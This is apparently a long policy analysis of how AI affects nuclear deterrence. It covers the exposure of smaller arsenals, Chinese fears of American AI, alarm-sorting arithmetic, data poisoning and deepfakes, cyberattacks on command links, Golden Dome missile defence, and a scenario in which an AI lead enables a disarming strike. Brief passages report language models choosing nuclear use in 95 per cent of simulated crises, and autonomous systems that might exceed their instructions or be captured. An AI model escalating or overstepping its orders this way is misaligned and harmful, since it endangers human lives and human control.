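An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by killing Kim, who alone commands the nuclear forces. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders if the North uses nuclear weapons. North Korea responded to this threat in September 2022 with a law that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system.

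The law doesn't specify how this would work. "Automatically" could mean that officers already have permission to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang, without any machine deciding. The difference may not matter much for deterrence, because an attacker who could track Kim perfectly would still have to worry about every surviving launcher crew.

But the same arrangement makes a communications failure dangerous. In a conventional war, American or South Korean forces would want to jam radios, hack networks and bomb command posts, and a crew that lost contact could conclude that Kim was dead. The law also doesn't help if an attacker has already destroyed the launchers.

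### India and Pakistan at close range

India and Pakistan both keep most of their warheads on land and have some for aircraft, but only India has missile submarines. They share a border, so neither has the half-hour of warning that an intercontinental missile would give. A ballistic missile can fly 700 km, the range of India's Agni-1, in six or seven minutes. Four of the Pakistani army's nine corps commands lie within 150 km of India, and so does the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear forces. Launching on warning is hardly possible in so few minutes, particularly for a state that keeps its warheads in storage.

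Clary and Narang, two American political scientists, argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that India was developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. For decades, Indian leaders have struggled with how to respond to terrorist attacks that they blame Pakistan for supporting, because a large conventional response could bring Pakistani nuclear strikes on Indian troops. India officially threatens massive retaliation for such strikes, but many observers doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians in response. A smaller response would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities.

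A strike on Pakistan's few dozen strategic weapons would seem to solve that problem. The prospect of one would also put pressure on Pakistan to fire before it lost its weapons and on India to strike before Pakistan fired, despite India's pledge of no first use.

B. S. Nagal, who had commanded India's nuclear forces, wrote in favour of first use against an unpredictable enemy and of sensors good enough to track that enemy's nuclear weapons day and night. Clary and Narang thought that the accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences India was buying exceeded what it needed for retaliation alone. Retired officers also told them that part of the force could be ready within minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that most of India's warheads are in storage, which implies a much slower response.

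Indian critics disputed this reading. *India and Counterforce* (2020), a reply from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, mainly objected that the case rested on remarks by mostly retired officials and on separate pieces of technology. Clary and Narang had conceded that nearly all of India's surveillance equipment has ordinary military uses. Long before this dispute, General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, dismissed disarming first strikes between small nuclear powers as "think-tank myths" in a remark reprinted by the Stimson Center.

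Clary and Narang called India's prospects of success in a disarming strike on Pakistan "dubious". Even if India destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's strategic weapons, about five missiles would remain, and Indian missile defences could not reliably stop them. But they warned that Pakistan must still respond to the possibility of a strike, by building more weapons or by dispersing them earlier in a crisis. That possibility could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even though the strike itself would probably fail.

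### What India and Pakistan can see

In 2003, India's best satellite images showed details about six metres across, too coarse to find a truck. By 2018, India had at least six satellites that could pick out objects of a metre or less, enough to tell one type of missile from another. It also had Israeli Heron drones that could fly 1,000 km and carry radar for following moving vehicles. Clary and Narang described how one drone could circle over a suspected storage site and track each launcher that left.

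India had only two radar satellites in 2018. At the rate Lieber and Press calculated for North Korea, those satellites would make about five useful passes a day over Pakistan, or one every five hours. A Pakistani launcher moving at 40 km/h could travel about 190 km in that time, compared with 16 km in the 24 minutes between allied passes over North Korea. Pakistan is also more than six times as large as North Korea. India approved a plan for 52 more surveillance satellites in 2024 but lost a new radar satellite in a failed launch in May 2025.

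Commercial images fill some of the gap in satellite coverage for both India and Pakistan. Clary and Narang noted that the company Planet photographed the Earth daily with 150 small satellites. Its pictures were too coarse to identify a launcher, but good enough to show that support vehicles had left a missile base. Pakistan has fewer satellites than India and may get help from China. A deputy chief of India's army said in July 2025 that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during that year's fighting.

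AI would help India compare daily photographs of Pakistani bases and sort drone footage, but India may go several hours at a time without new images to analyze.

### The fighting of May 2025

In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Conventional missiles can evidently reach fixed sites that matter to Pakistan's nuclear forces, and an attacker does not need AI to find those sites.

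The fighting was much less of a test of India's ability to find Pakistan's missile launchers. India did not set out to destroy Pakistan's nuclear missiles, and it did not control the air. Its chief of defence staff acknowledged that India had lost fighter aircraft. A Heron drone could not have circled safely over a Pakistani missile base for days, as Israeli drones could over Iran.

Some of India's missiles also created a risk of misunderstanding. India used the BrahMos, a fast cruise missile that a Russian defence official had described as able to carry a nuclear warhead. India has not officially given it a nuclear role, but a Pakistani commander would have only minutes to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear-armed.

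Pakistan announced a new rocket force for conventional missiles that August. If the force's launchers resemble Pakistan's nuclear ones, India will have more vehicles to sort through in a future war. The new launchers would also give India a reason to attack missile trucks early in a conventional conflict, and it might destroy nuclear launchers by mistake.

### AI in India's nuclear-related systems

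Very little official information exists on this subject. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that a 2022 report from India's Department of Defence Production covered a wide range of military AI without using the word "nuclear". A defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare in 2018 but gave no details. Most public discussion comes from academics and retired officers.

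The applications that Saalman could document are mostly indirect:

- The director of a state missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it uses AI to speed up production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.
- India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an imaging system whose AI processor works up to 100 times faster than earlier models.
- The navy is thought to be adding AI to the systems that monitor machinery on its next warships, including nuclear-powered ones.
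- State companies and laboratories are developing underwater drones for surveillance, which might one day follow Pakistani or Chinese submarines.

Only the Rafale's imaging system has an obvious use in finding launchers today, and the aircraft would have to fly within range of them. None of this shows that India uses AI to choose nuclear targets or advise on launches, but India publishes too little to rule it out.

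India must also consider China, which has far better satellites and more than three times as many warheads. India's first missile submarine carried a missile with a range of about 750 km, which could reach Pakistan but no large Chinese city from Indian waters. In November 2024 India tested a missile with a range of about 3,500 km from a newer submarine. Once such submarines patrol regularly, software that finds truck-mounted missiles will no longer be enough for China to disarm India.

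### Britain and France: one boat at sea

Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps one at sea, with about 40 warheads. In a surprise attack, its whole ability to retaliate would depend on that boat. France also has four missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol. It has enough missiles to fill three of them and assigns these about 240 warheads, or roughly 80 per boat.

Each detection matters far more to a state with few submarines at sea than to the United States. Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given submarine and a 90 per cent chance of sinking one it has found. A state with one boat on patrol then has a 9 per cent chance of losing it. With two boats, the chance of losing both is about 0.8 per cent, provided that finding one doesn't make it easier to find the other.

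Britain might struggle to send out a submarine because its boats are old and repairs have taken longer than planned. In 2025 one returned from a patrol of more than 200 days, and a boat that stays out that long needs more maintenance before it can sail again.

The 10 per cent figure is almost certainly too high for an open-ocean search, because British and French boats are very quiet, as the 2009 collision between one of each suggests. Russia's navy is the only plausible enemy among the few that could attempt such a search. Its attack submarines would have to leave northern waters, slip past allied sensors and aircraft, and avoid the British and French submarines that protect the missile boats. An attack on Britain would also risk American retaliation, which the calculation does not include.

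Russia would have a better chance of finding British and French missile submarines near their ports. Every British patrol begins at one base on the River Clyde in Scotland, and every French patrol at one near Brest, so Russia knows where to wait. The Sunday Times reported in April 2025 that Russian sensors had been found in the seas around Britain, and that the military suspected Russia was trying to gather information on British missile submarines. AI would make a network of such sensors more useful by picking out a quiet submarine from the noise of coastal shipping. But Britain and France can sweep these waters for sensors and drones, and AI can help them do it.

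Ludvik expected France and Britain to face a greater challenge than the United States and Russia, but did not estimate its size. Detection of a single submarine would certainly have worse consequences for them. The consequences would be worst for Britain, because France also has about 50 warheads for cruise missiles on fighter aircraft, which it could disperse in a crisis.

### Israel

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so the estimate of 90 warheads is uncertain. The ten or so that Kristensen and Korda assign to submarines matter most for a second strike. Outside analysts suspect that some of Israel's German-built diesel submarines can launch nuclear-armed cruise missiles, but no government has confirmed this.

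If Israel's submarines carry nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find them as well as hit the land bases. If they don't, the whole arsenal is probably at a few sites in a country smaller than Belgium. A power with satellites like those of the United States or Russia could already watch those sites constantly, so AI would add little.

None of Israel's present enemies is well placed to destroy its nuclear weapons in a first strike. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it fought Israel in 2025 and 2026, and its conventional missiles would have had great difficulty destroying weapons deep underground. Israel also has strong missile defences and far better intelligence on Iran than Iran has on Israel.

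### Which of the six are most exposed?

This ranking considers the enemies most likely to attempt a first strike on each state, with the forces and sensors they have now.

| Rank | State | Warheads | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most exposed) | North Korea | 60 | Small territory and weak air defences against the country with the best sensors |
| 2 | Pakistan | 170 | Stored warheads, none at sea, and a hostile neighbour minutes away |
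| 3 | India | 190 | Mostly stored warheads that China could target, but a large territory and some missiles at sea |
| 4 | Britain | 225 | One boat to find, but it is quiet and only Russia is likely to hunt it |
| 5 | France | 290 | Similar to Britain, with aircraft as a second means of retaliation |
| 6 (least exposed) | Israel | 90 | No current enemy has both nuclear weapons and the sensors to find its forces |

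Pakistan and India rank close together, though a stronger Indian satellite fleet would widen the gap. Israel's rank is the least certain because it depends on the adversary. Against the United States or Russia, it might rank near the top.

A smaller arsenal does not necessarily make a state weaker. The clearest example is Israel, which has the second-smallest arsenal and the least to fear at present. Having more ways to deliver nuclear weapons does not necessarily make a state safer either. India can deliver them from land, sea and air, but it is more exposed than Britain, which uses only submarines, the hardest type to find.

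An arsenal's size and variety would matter much more after a sudden breakthrough in detection. If Russia learned to track quiet submarines, Britain could quickly go from fourth most vulnerable to most vulnerable, since Russia would need to find only one submarine. By contrast, even an attacker with excellent sensors would have to find nearly all of North Korea's more than 200 launchers.

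## AI in warning and command, and what Chinese researchers fear

Many Chinese researchers fear that the United States will make a breakthrough that suddenly exposes a small arsenal, and that AI will let it strike before China can respond. No state is known to have made such a breakthrough. The New York Times review, published on 23 November 2026, drew on more than 100 Chinese studies and on interviews with experts and former American officials.

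聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review, gives the fullest account of the fear. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China worries that AI will let the United States strike a weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said Beijing must consider whether Washington, in an extreme case, might combine AI reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation.

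### The 90-second claim

Stanciuc quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing as writing that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* calls this a scenario, and the Taiwanese report calls it hypothetical. Neither cites a test, a calculation or an American document to support it.

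The 15 to 30 minutes seem to be the time an American president would have during an attack, since they are close to the flight times of missiles fired from a submarine (about 14 minutes) and from another continent (about 30). Software can't change that time, but AI could speed up the work done within it, such as checking the warning, identifying the targets and preparing options. A president who received the results in 90 seconds would have more time to think. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (War on the Rocks, 2022) also argued that better tools could give commanders more time and so have a stabilising effect.

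A fast US decision would threaten China more if the United States struck first, because a mobile launcher keeps moving while the president decides. Li's formula gives the number of warheads needed to bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached. If the launcher drives at 40 km/h and the missile flies for 14 minutes, the attacker needs about 160 warheads per launcher after a 30-minute decision, about 70 after a 15-minute decision and about 20 after a 90-second decision. Even at 20 per launcher, attacking all 136 of China's long-range launchers would take more warheads than the United States has deployed. A faster decision would also make no difference against a launcher already parked in a tunnel.

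American officials describe more modest plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also said it needed data scientists and a way to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests adoption was at an early stage. Saalman surveyed official and technical sources and found signs of AI in diagnostics, bomber maintenance and planning, testing, and management of the warhead stockpile, none of which would produce a 90-second launch decision.

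Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that armed forces gain from a technology only when they work it into their training, doctrine and routines, which they do slowly. Even if engineers built a system that could produce a strike plan in 90 seconds, commanders would need years to learn when to trust it.

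The Chinese researchers still have grounds for concern. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. China's missile force follows Strategic Command's public statements closely. Beijing may see an American promise to make decisions faster as preparation for a first strike, even if Washington considers it routine modernisation.

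### Weakening belief in retaliation

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI threatens China's deterrent in an August 2018 report for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), before the current AI models existed. CISS's English summary, *Uncertainties* (2020), starts from the view that AI was still "weak", meaning that each system could do only a specific task.

Chen and Zhu argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, even if it didn't destroy a state's ability to retaliate. They thought American progress in tracking mobile launchers was already worrying China and Russia more. Hard-to-detect drones could also let a state attack at lower risk. Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and the resulting arms race could push them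 to deploy unsafe AI. A government might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

This argument depends on what each government believes about the other. If American leaders think AI will let them destroy nearly all of China's weapons, they may take more risks in a crisis. If Chinese leaders suspect, even wrongly, that American leaders think so, they have reason to expect an attack and prepare for one. Wu had found it reassuring that each government knew its own weaknesses and overestimated the other's strength. But exaggerated fears of American AI could make China less secure without making the United States more cautious.

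The Chinese writer Huang Zhong (2020) predicted that the state ahead in AI would rely more on strategic nuclear weapons, or threats to use them, to gain an overall advantage. Huang also wrote that a state losing an AI-driven war might use tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, to regain the initiative locally. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argued that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. They recommended that China greatly improve its ability to fight with AI while promoting international rules for military AI.

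A hundred studies that report the same fear are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws on Western writing, including reports of how AI could improve detection and targeting. Chinese researchers can therefore treat an American article that speculates about finding Chinese launchers as a sign of what the United States can do. La Nouvelle Tribune pointed out that the New York Times review also included no official statement from Beijing.

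### Chinese researchers who disagree

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI-guided drones threaten China's nuclear force. In 2021, an article in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning systems before China could retaliate. According to the Jamestown Foundation, others replied that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy hardened silos and have shorter ranges than ballistic missiles. Launchers in mountain caves would also be hard for drones to reach.

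The Ukrainian and Israeli attacks with smuggled drones in 2025 weakened the sceptics' case about launchers in their garrisons, but the sceptics still seem right about silos and deep tunnels.

Some researchers think AI could also make nuclear crises safer. Chen and Zhu thought that by improving reconnaissance, AI could give leaders more reliable information when governments distrust each other and have to guess at intentions. They also thought it could help inspectors verify disarmament. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

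These hopes are reasonable for a satellite image that shows an enemy's forces at rest, but better reconnaissance is less reassuring when it also provides targets. If an image showed Washington that China's launchers were still in their garrisons, it would calm a leader who feared an attack, but it would also show a leader planning one that it was a good time to strike.

### Sorting alarms

China's move towards launching on warning gives it a strong reason to use AI on warning data. Chinese experts worry that information about an enemy's actions could overwhelm commanders, and they hope software could quickly separate real alarms from false ones. Such software would compare the heat, path and timing of each event with patterns it had learned, and alert officers when the match was close enough.

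Even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a country's sensors record 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and reflected sunlight. The software wrongly labels one event in 100,000 as an attack, which means one false alarm every ten years, and it catches 99 per cent of real attacks. If the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000, the formula is:

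Chance that an alarm is real = expected real alarms / (expected real alarms + expected false alarms)

That is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent. The table compares this with three other cases. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Situation | Expected false alarms | Expected real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of peace, one type of sensor | 0.1 | 0.00099 | 1% |
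| The same, with a tenth as many false alarms | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 9% |
| A year of peace, with radar confirmation | 0.0001 | 0.00098 | 91% |
| A month of crisis with a one-in-20 chance of attack, one type of sensor | 0.0083 | 0.0495 | 86% |

The radar in the third row catches 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Adding it helps far more than improving the software, but waiting for it takes several of the few minutes available. The benefit also depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. If one AI system merged the satellite and radar data into a single score, an error in that system could affect both.

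The software in the fourth row is the same as in the first, but leaders have much more reason to believe its alarms. Their estimate of the danger might be wrong, though. If they think the chance of an attack that month is one in 20 when it is really one in 1,000, they will be 86 per cent sure that an alarm is real when the true chance is only 11 per cent. Leaders are more likely to make this mistake if they believe that AI has made a first strike more tempting to their enemy.

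No country has recordings of a large nuclear strike, so engineers would have to train AI warning software on simulations and test launches. Nobody can check how well it would recognise a real attack. One Chinese observer warned that a shortage of good data could make AI models unreliable in nuclear systems.

Some Chinese scholars also expect AI to suggest responses to an attack. One possible problem is that it might suggest using nuclear weapons too readily. In a King's College London study, large language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated international crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article argued that fear of AI launching weapons distracts people from more realistic threats. No government is known to let such a model advise on a launch, and choices in a simulation have no real consequences.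 But an officer with ten minutes left to respond might have no time to work out an alternative to the AI's suggestions.

### Poisoned data and deepfakes

An enemy could also try to mislead the software through data poisoning, which means feeding a model false or selective information so that it draws the wrong conclusions. The PLA Daily described an enemy that works out which signs the model treats as important, then shows some activities and hides others. In 2026 two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic.

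China could keep sending vehicles to its empty silos until American software flagged every silo or analysts stopped trusting the software. Chen and Zhu recommended this kind of deception as a defence, along with attacks on the enemy's sensors and AI-generated data designed to fool its software. They also warned that such tricks would make misjudgement more likely. If deception led the enemy's software to report launch preparations that weren't happening, it might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

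Deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI, would be used to deceive people. Chinese analysts imagine someone leaking a deepfake video of a senior leader to another country's intelligence service. A fake voice should not be enough to launch a missile, because launch orders normally need codes, but it could still affect how a government judges its enemy's intentions. The danger might be greatest in North Korea, where a crew that had lost contact with Pyongyang might take a fake report of Kim's death as the signal to retaliate.

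### Attacks on command links

A government whose missiles all survived an attack could still fail to retaliate if the launch order never arrived. Research that Saalman cites suggests a Chinese nuclear order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. Lower-level command posts may be underground, on vehicles or in aircraft. Sending orders directly is fast and gives hackers fewer points to attack, but it depends heavily on the connection out of Beijing.

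AI could help an attacker search nuclear command networks for weaknesses and write malicious software that changes its own code to avoid detection. Chinese analysts cite American attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks under Presidents Bush and Obama as an example of what China might face. AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026. But the public evidence comes from ordinary computer systems, and nuclear command networks are usually more isolated.

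Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair their own weaknesses, and can add more links. If three independent links each had a one-in-five chance of failing, all three would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If the links shared flawed software, a single attack might cut them all. Chinese specialists therefore recommend more backup systems and networks whose layout is harder to predict.

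An attacker planning a first strike would also have trouble relying on a cyberattack. The attacker couldn't fully test it in advance without revealing it, and the defender might fix the vulnerability at any time. If the cyberattack failed, the defender could still fire its surviving missiles. Cutting communication links would be more useful for delaying a response, as Winter-Levy suggested. China is more exposed to such a delay than North Korea because Chinese crews act only on orders from the top.

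A cyber intrusion could cause a crisis even if nobody meant it as an attack. Analysts from China's National University of Defense Technology warned that a fast cyberattack could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, because the attacker is hard to identify quickly. The pressure would be greater on a state that launches on warning. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution noted that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The targeted country would struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack, and its leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond.

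### Which states would automate?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) lists the dangers that studies of AI and nuclear weapons usually raise, including machine error, accidents, the loss of human checks on escalation, and speed. In a 2019 paper, Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that countries may be more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear for their second-strike capability.

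Whether an automated launch system is worth the risk depends on how confident a state is that it could retaliate without one. Suppose the system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake. It would add almost nothing for a state that is confident of retaliating anyway, but a state that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles within minutes might accept the risk, because the system could be its only credible threat.

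American submarines could retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the United States does not need a machine to launch in minutes. Official policy keeps a human in control of launch decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discussed why the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command and Russia does.

Russia fits this argument less obviously. No attacker could expect to destroy all its missiles, yet it keeps Perimeter as a backup for sending launch orders. The argument still applies if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that leaders and communications will survive. But the Soviet designers of Perimeter rejected a version that would launch by itself.

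North Korea has the strongest motive of the four to automate retaliation. Its forces are the most exposed, and its law already calls for automatic retaliation, though officers rather than software would probably carry it out. But an automated system would need reliable sensors to detect an attack, and North Korea's are poor, so it may lack the means to build one.

China is the hardest case for the argument. Its ability to launch a second strike was doubtful for decades, yet its leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of making them survivable. The argument fits recent behaviour better, since China is building up its warning sensors and its experts are discussing using AI to process the data. Xi distrusts his officers. Software might appeal to him because it needs fewer trusted people, but he might be just as reluctant to trust the engineers who wrote it.

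Insecurity seems to make these four states interested in automation, but political control and technical ability decide how far each government goes. Horowitz and his co-authors claimed only that insecure states "may be more likely" to take the risk, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### What fear can do without the technology

Fear of American AI did not start China's nuclear expansion. China's missile force ordered more research on early warning counterstrike in 2010, eight years before the Tsinghua report. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) finds in Chinese sources that, since the 1960s, the size of the force has followed leaders' views of their main adversary. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) says Chinese leaders understand a stable relationship with Washington to mean, above all, American acceptance of China's political system.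 If so, proof that American AI can't find Chinese missiles would not be enough to end the expansion.

The fear could still make the expansion larger. In the earlier example of 136 dispersed launchers, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of detecting each one on the road, and the same chance at its hiding place, would leave about 33 intact. If Chinese planners came to believe that AI had raised both chances to 90 per cent, they would expect only 15 to survive. They would then think they needed about 304 launchers for 33 to survive. If American sensors had not improved, about 74 of the 304 would survive an attack, more than twice as many as before.

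China might also disperse its launchers sooner in a crisis, load warheads earlier or rely more on launch on warning, though each is dangerous. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the New York Times reported that this fear could make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

Americans also react to possible technologies. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman describes, warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous systems could threaten American missile submarines. It suggested that the United States consider putting intercontinental missiles on trucks as a supplement. No navy has shown that it can track those submarines across the open ocean.

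## Missile defence and the prospect of a decisive AI lead

An attacker that cannot find all of an enemy's missiles may still hope to shoot down the ones it missed. Missile defence therefore matters most against a state with few weapons left, because interceptors that might stop most of 30 warheads would stop only a tiny part of 1,000. CSIS expects China's mobile force to keep fewer than 30 working warheads after an American strike on alerted launchers in the 2030s. Russia could fire roughly 1,000 if much of its force launched before the attack landed.

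### Today's interceptors

A ballistic missile's flight has three phases. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, each gives the defender a different problem:

- In the boost phase, which lasts less than three minutes for a modern solid-fuel missile, the rocket is bright and still carries all its warheads. The interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach it in time.
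- In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes alongside any decoys. The defender has time to shoot but struggles to tell which objects are real.
- In the terminal phase, the last 30 seconds or so, the air slows light decoys and exposes the warheads. A battery can then defend only a small area.

The United States has one system designed to stop intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale estimates that each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead would destroy it about 96 per cent of the time if their misses were unrelated, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads.

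The 55 per cent figure may be too high. War on the Rocks describes the tests as few and scripted for success, without realistic decoys, multiple warheads or attacks on the system's sensors. Other countries have less extensive missile defences. Russia can defend only the area around Moscow, and China has no known nationwide system.

### How many warheads get through

When the incoming objects outnumber the interceptors, the expected result is:

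Warheads destroyed = interceptors × chance of a hit × share of objects that are real warheads

When the interceptors outnumber the objects, the defender fires several at each, and a warhead gets through only if they all miss. The table uses the 55 per cent hit rate. In the decoy rows, each warhead comes with nine decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from it. In the software rows, AI discards eight of the nine decoys and never discards a real warhead. The decoy and software figures are illustrative.

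| Defence | Out of 30 warheads, number that get through | Out of 1,000 warheads, number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 44 interceptors, no decoys | 10 | 976 |
| 44 interceptors, decoys | 28 | 998 |
| 44 interceptors, decoys and better software | 18 | 988 |
| 1,000 interceptors, no decoys | 0 | 450 |
| 1,000 interceptors, decoys | 2 | 945 |
| 1,000 interceptors, decoys and better software | 0 | 725 |

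Today's interceptors could stop about two-thirds of a 30-warhead retaliation if China used no decoys, but almost none of it if China used good ones. Against 1,000 warheads, they would make no practical difference, with or without decoys.

If an average of two warheads get through, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one does. To have roughly a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 30 warheads, the defender would have to fire seven interceptors at every object, which takes 210 interceptors without decoys and 2,100 with them. At $70 million each, the price the head of the Missile Defense Agency gave in 2011, these would cost about $15 billion and $147 billion respectively.

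The calculation overstates the defender's chances in one respect. Interceptors share sensors and software, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. If there were a one-in-ten chance that decoys would fool every interceptor, a state with 1,000 interceptors would still face a one-in-ten chance that all 30 warheads arrived.

AI could help missile defence most by telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that rivals have strong reason to hide what their decoys look like. They could also alter their missile tests to teach American software the wrong patterns.

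### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, would expand the ground-based defences, add satellites that detect and track missiles, and put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase. Software would have to link these systems. An orbiting interceptor would have three to five minutes to reach its target, so computers would probably have to choose the target and the satellite that fires at it.

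General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has given a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

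The interceptors in orbit account for most of the CBO's figure. It assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage just ten intercontinental missiles at once. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so nearly all of them are out of range at any moment, and keeping 20 within range, two for each missile, would take all 7,800. Air drag would bring the satellites down after about five years, so maintaining 7,800 for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Even then, the CBO concluded, Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they have now.

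These figures depend on guesses about a design that the Pentagon has not published. Tom Karako of CSIS pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and types of space interceptors. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that Guetlein acknowledged to a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the technology exists but nobody yet knows whether the Pentagon can build it affordably and at scale. He said production will not go ahead if it can't.

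Golden Dome's near-term goal is much smaller than the one in Trump's order. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect and upgrade mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a state such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders before they can order a response. A second stage would follow in 2035 with lasers and other technology that isn't ready, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. A defence against decapitation protects America's ability to retaliate. But interceptors that could stop a few North Korean missiles could also stop a few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. In May 2025 Russia and China made the broader charge that the United States wants Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*.

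At the end of 2026 the Golden Dome programme is in some trouble. The Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop space-based interceptors, with flight demonstrations due in 2027. On 30 November Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had dropped several of the companies from parts of the competition after the first milestone. SpaceX lost its place in the group writing the control software but is still competing on hardware, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*.

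Funding is the larger problem. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome for the 2027 fiscal year, but 98 per cent of it depends on a special budget bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Guetlein warned in August that the programme would probably end without the extra funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned its cost and the need for it, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*.

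### How an AI lead might end mutual deterrence

Pimpale, who also wrote the AI Frontiers article on what a disarming strike requires, thinks that AI could solve the cost problem. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. Either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI, and its systems can do most programming and routine office work. He argues that physics has never ruled out a disarming strike and that states have lacked only the money to build what it needs. His argument has five steps:

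1. AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork that make weapons expensive. A ground-based interceptor falls from about $70 million to about $3 million, and each one carries tens of small kill vehicles, the part that collides with a warhead.
2. The leading state attacks in peacetime, without warning. Almost all the enemy's weapons are then at known places, including silos, airfields, submarine ports and the garrisons of mobile launchers.
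3. Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast arrive in under ten minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a launch.
4. Radar satellites, laser-equipped satellites and underwater drones track the few submarines at sea. If the enemy has already dispersed its launchers, satellites look for them as well.
5. Interceptors on the ground and in orbit stop whatever survives.

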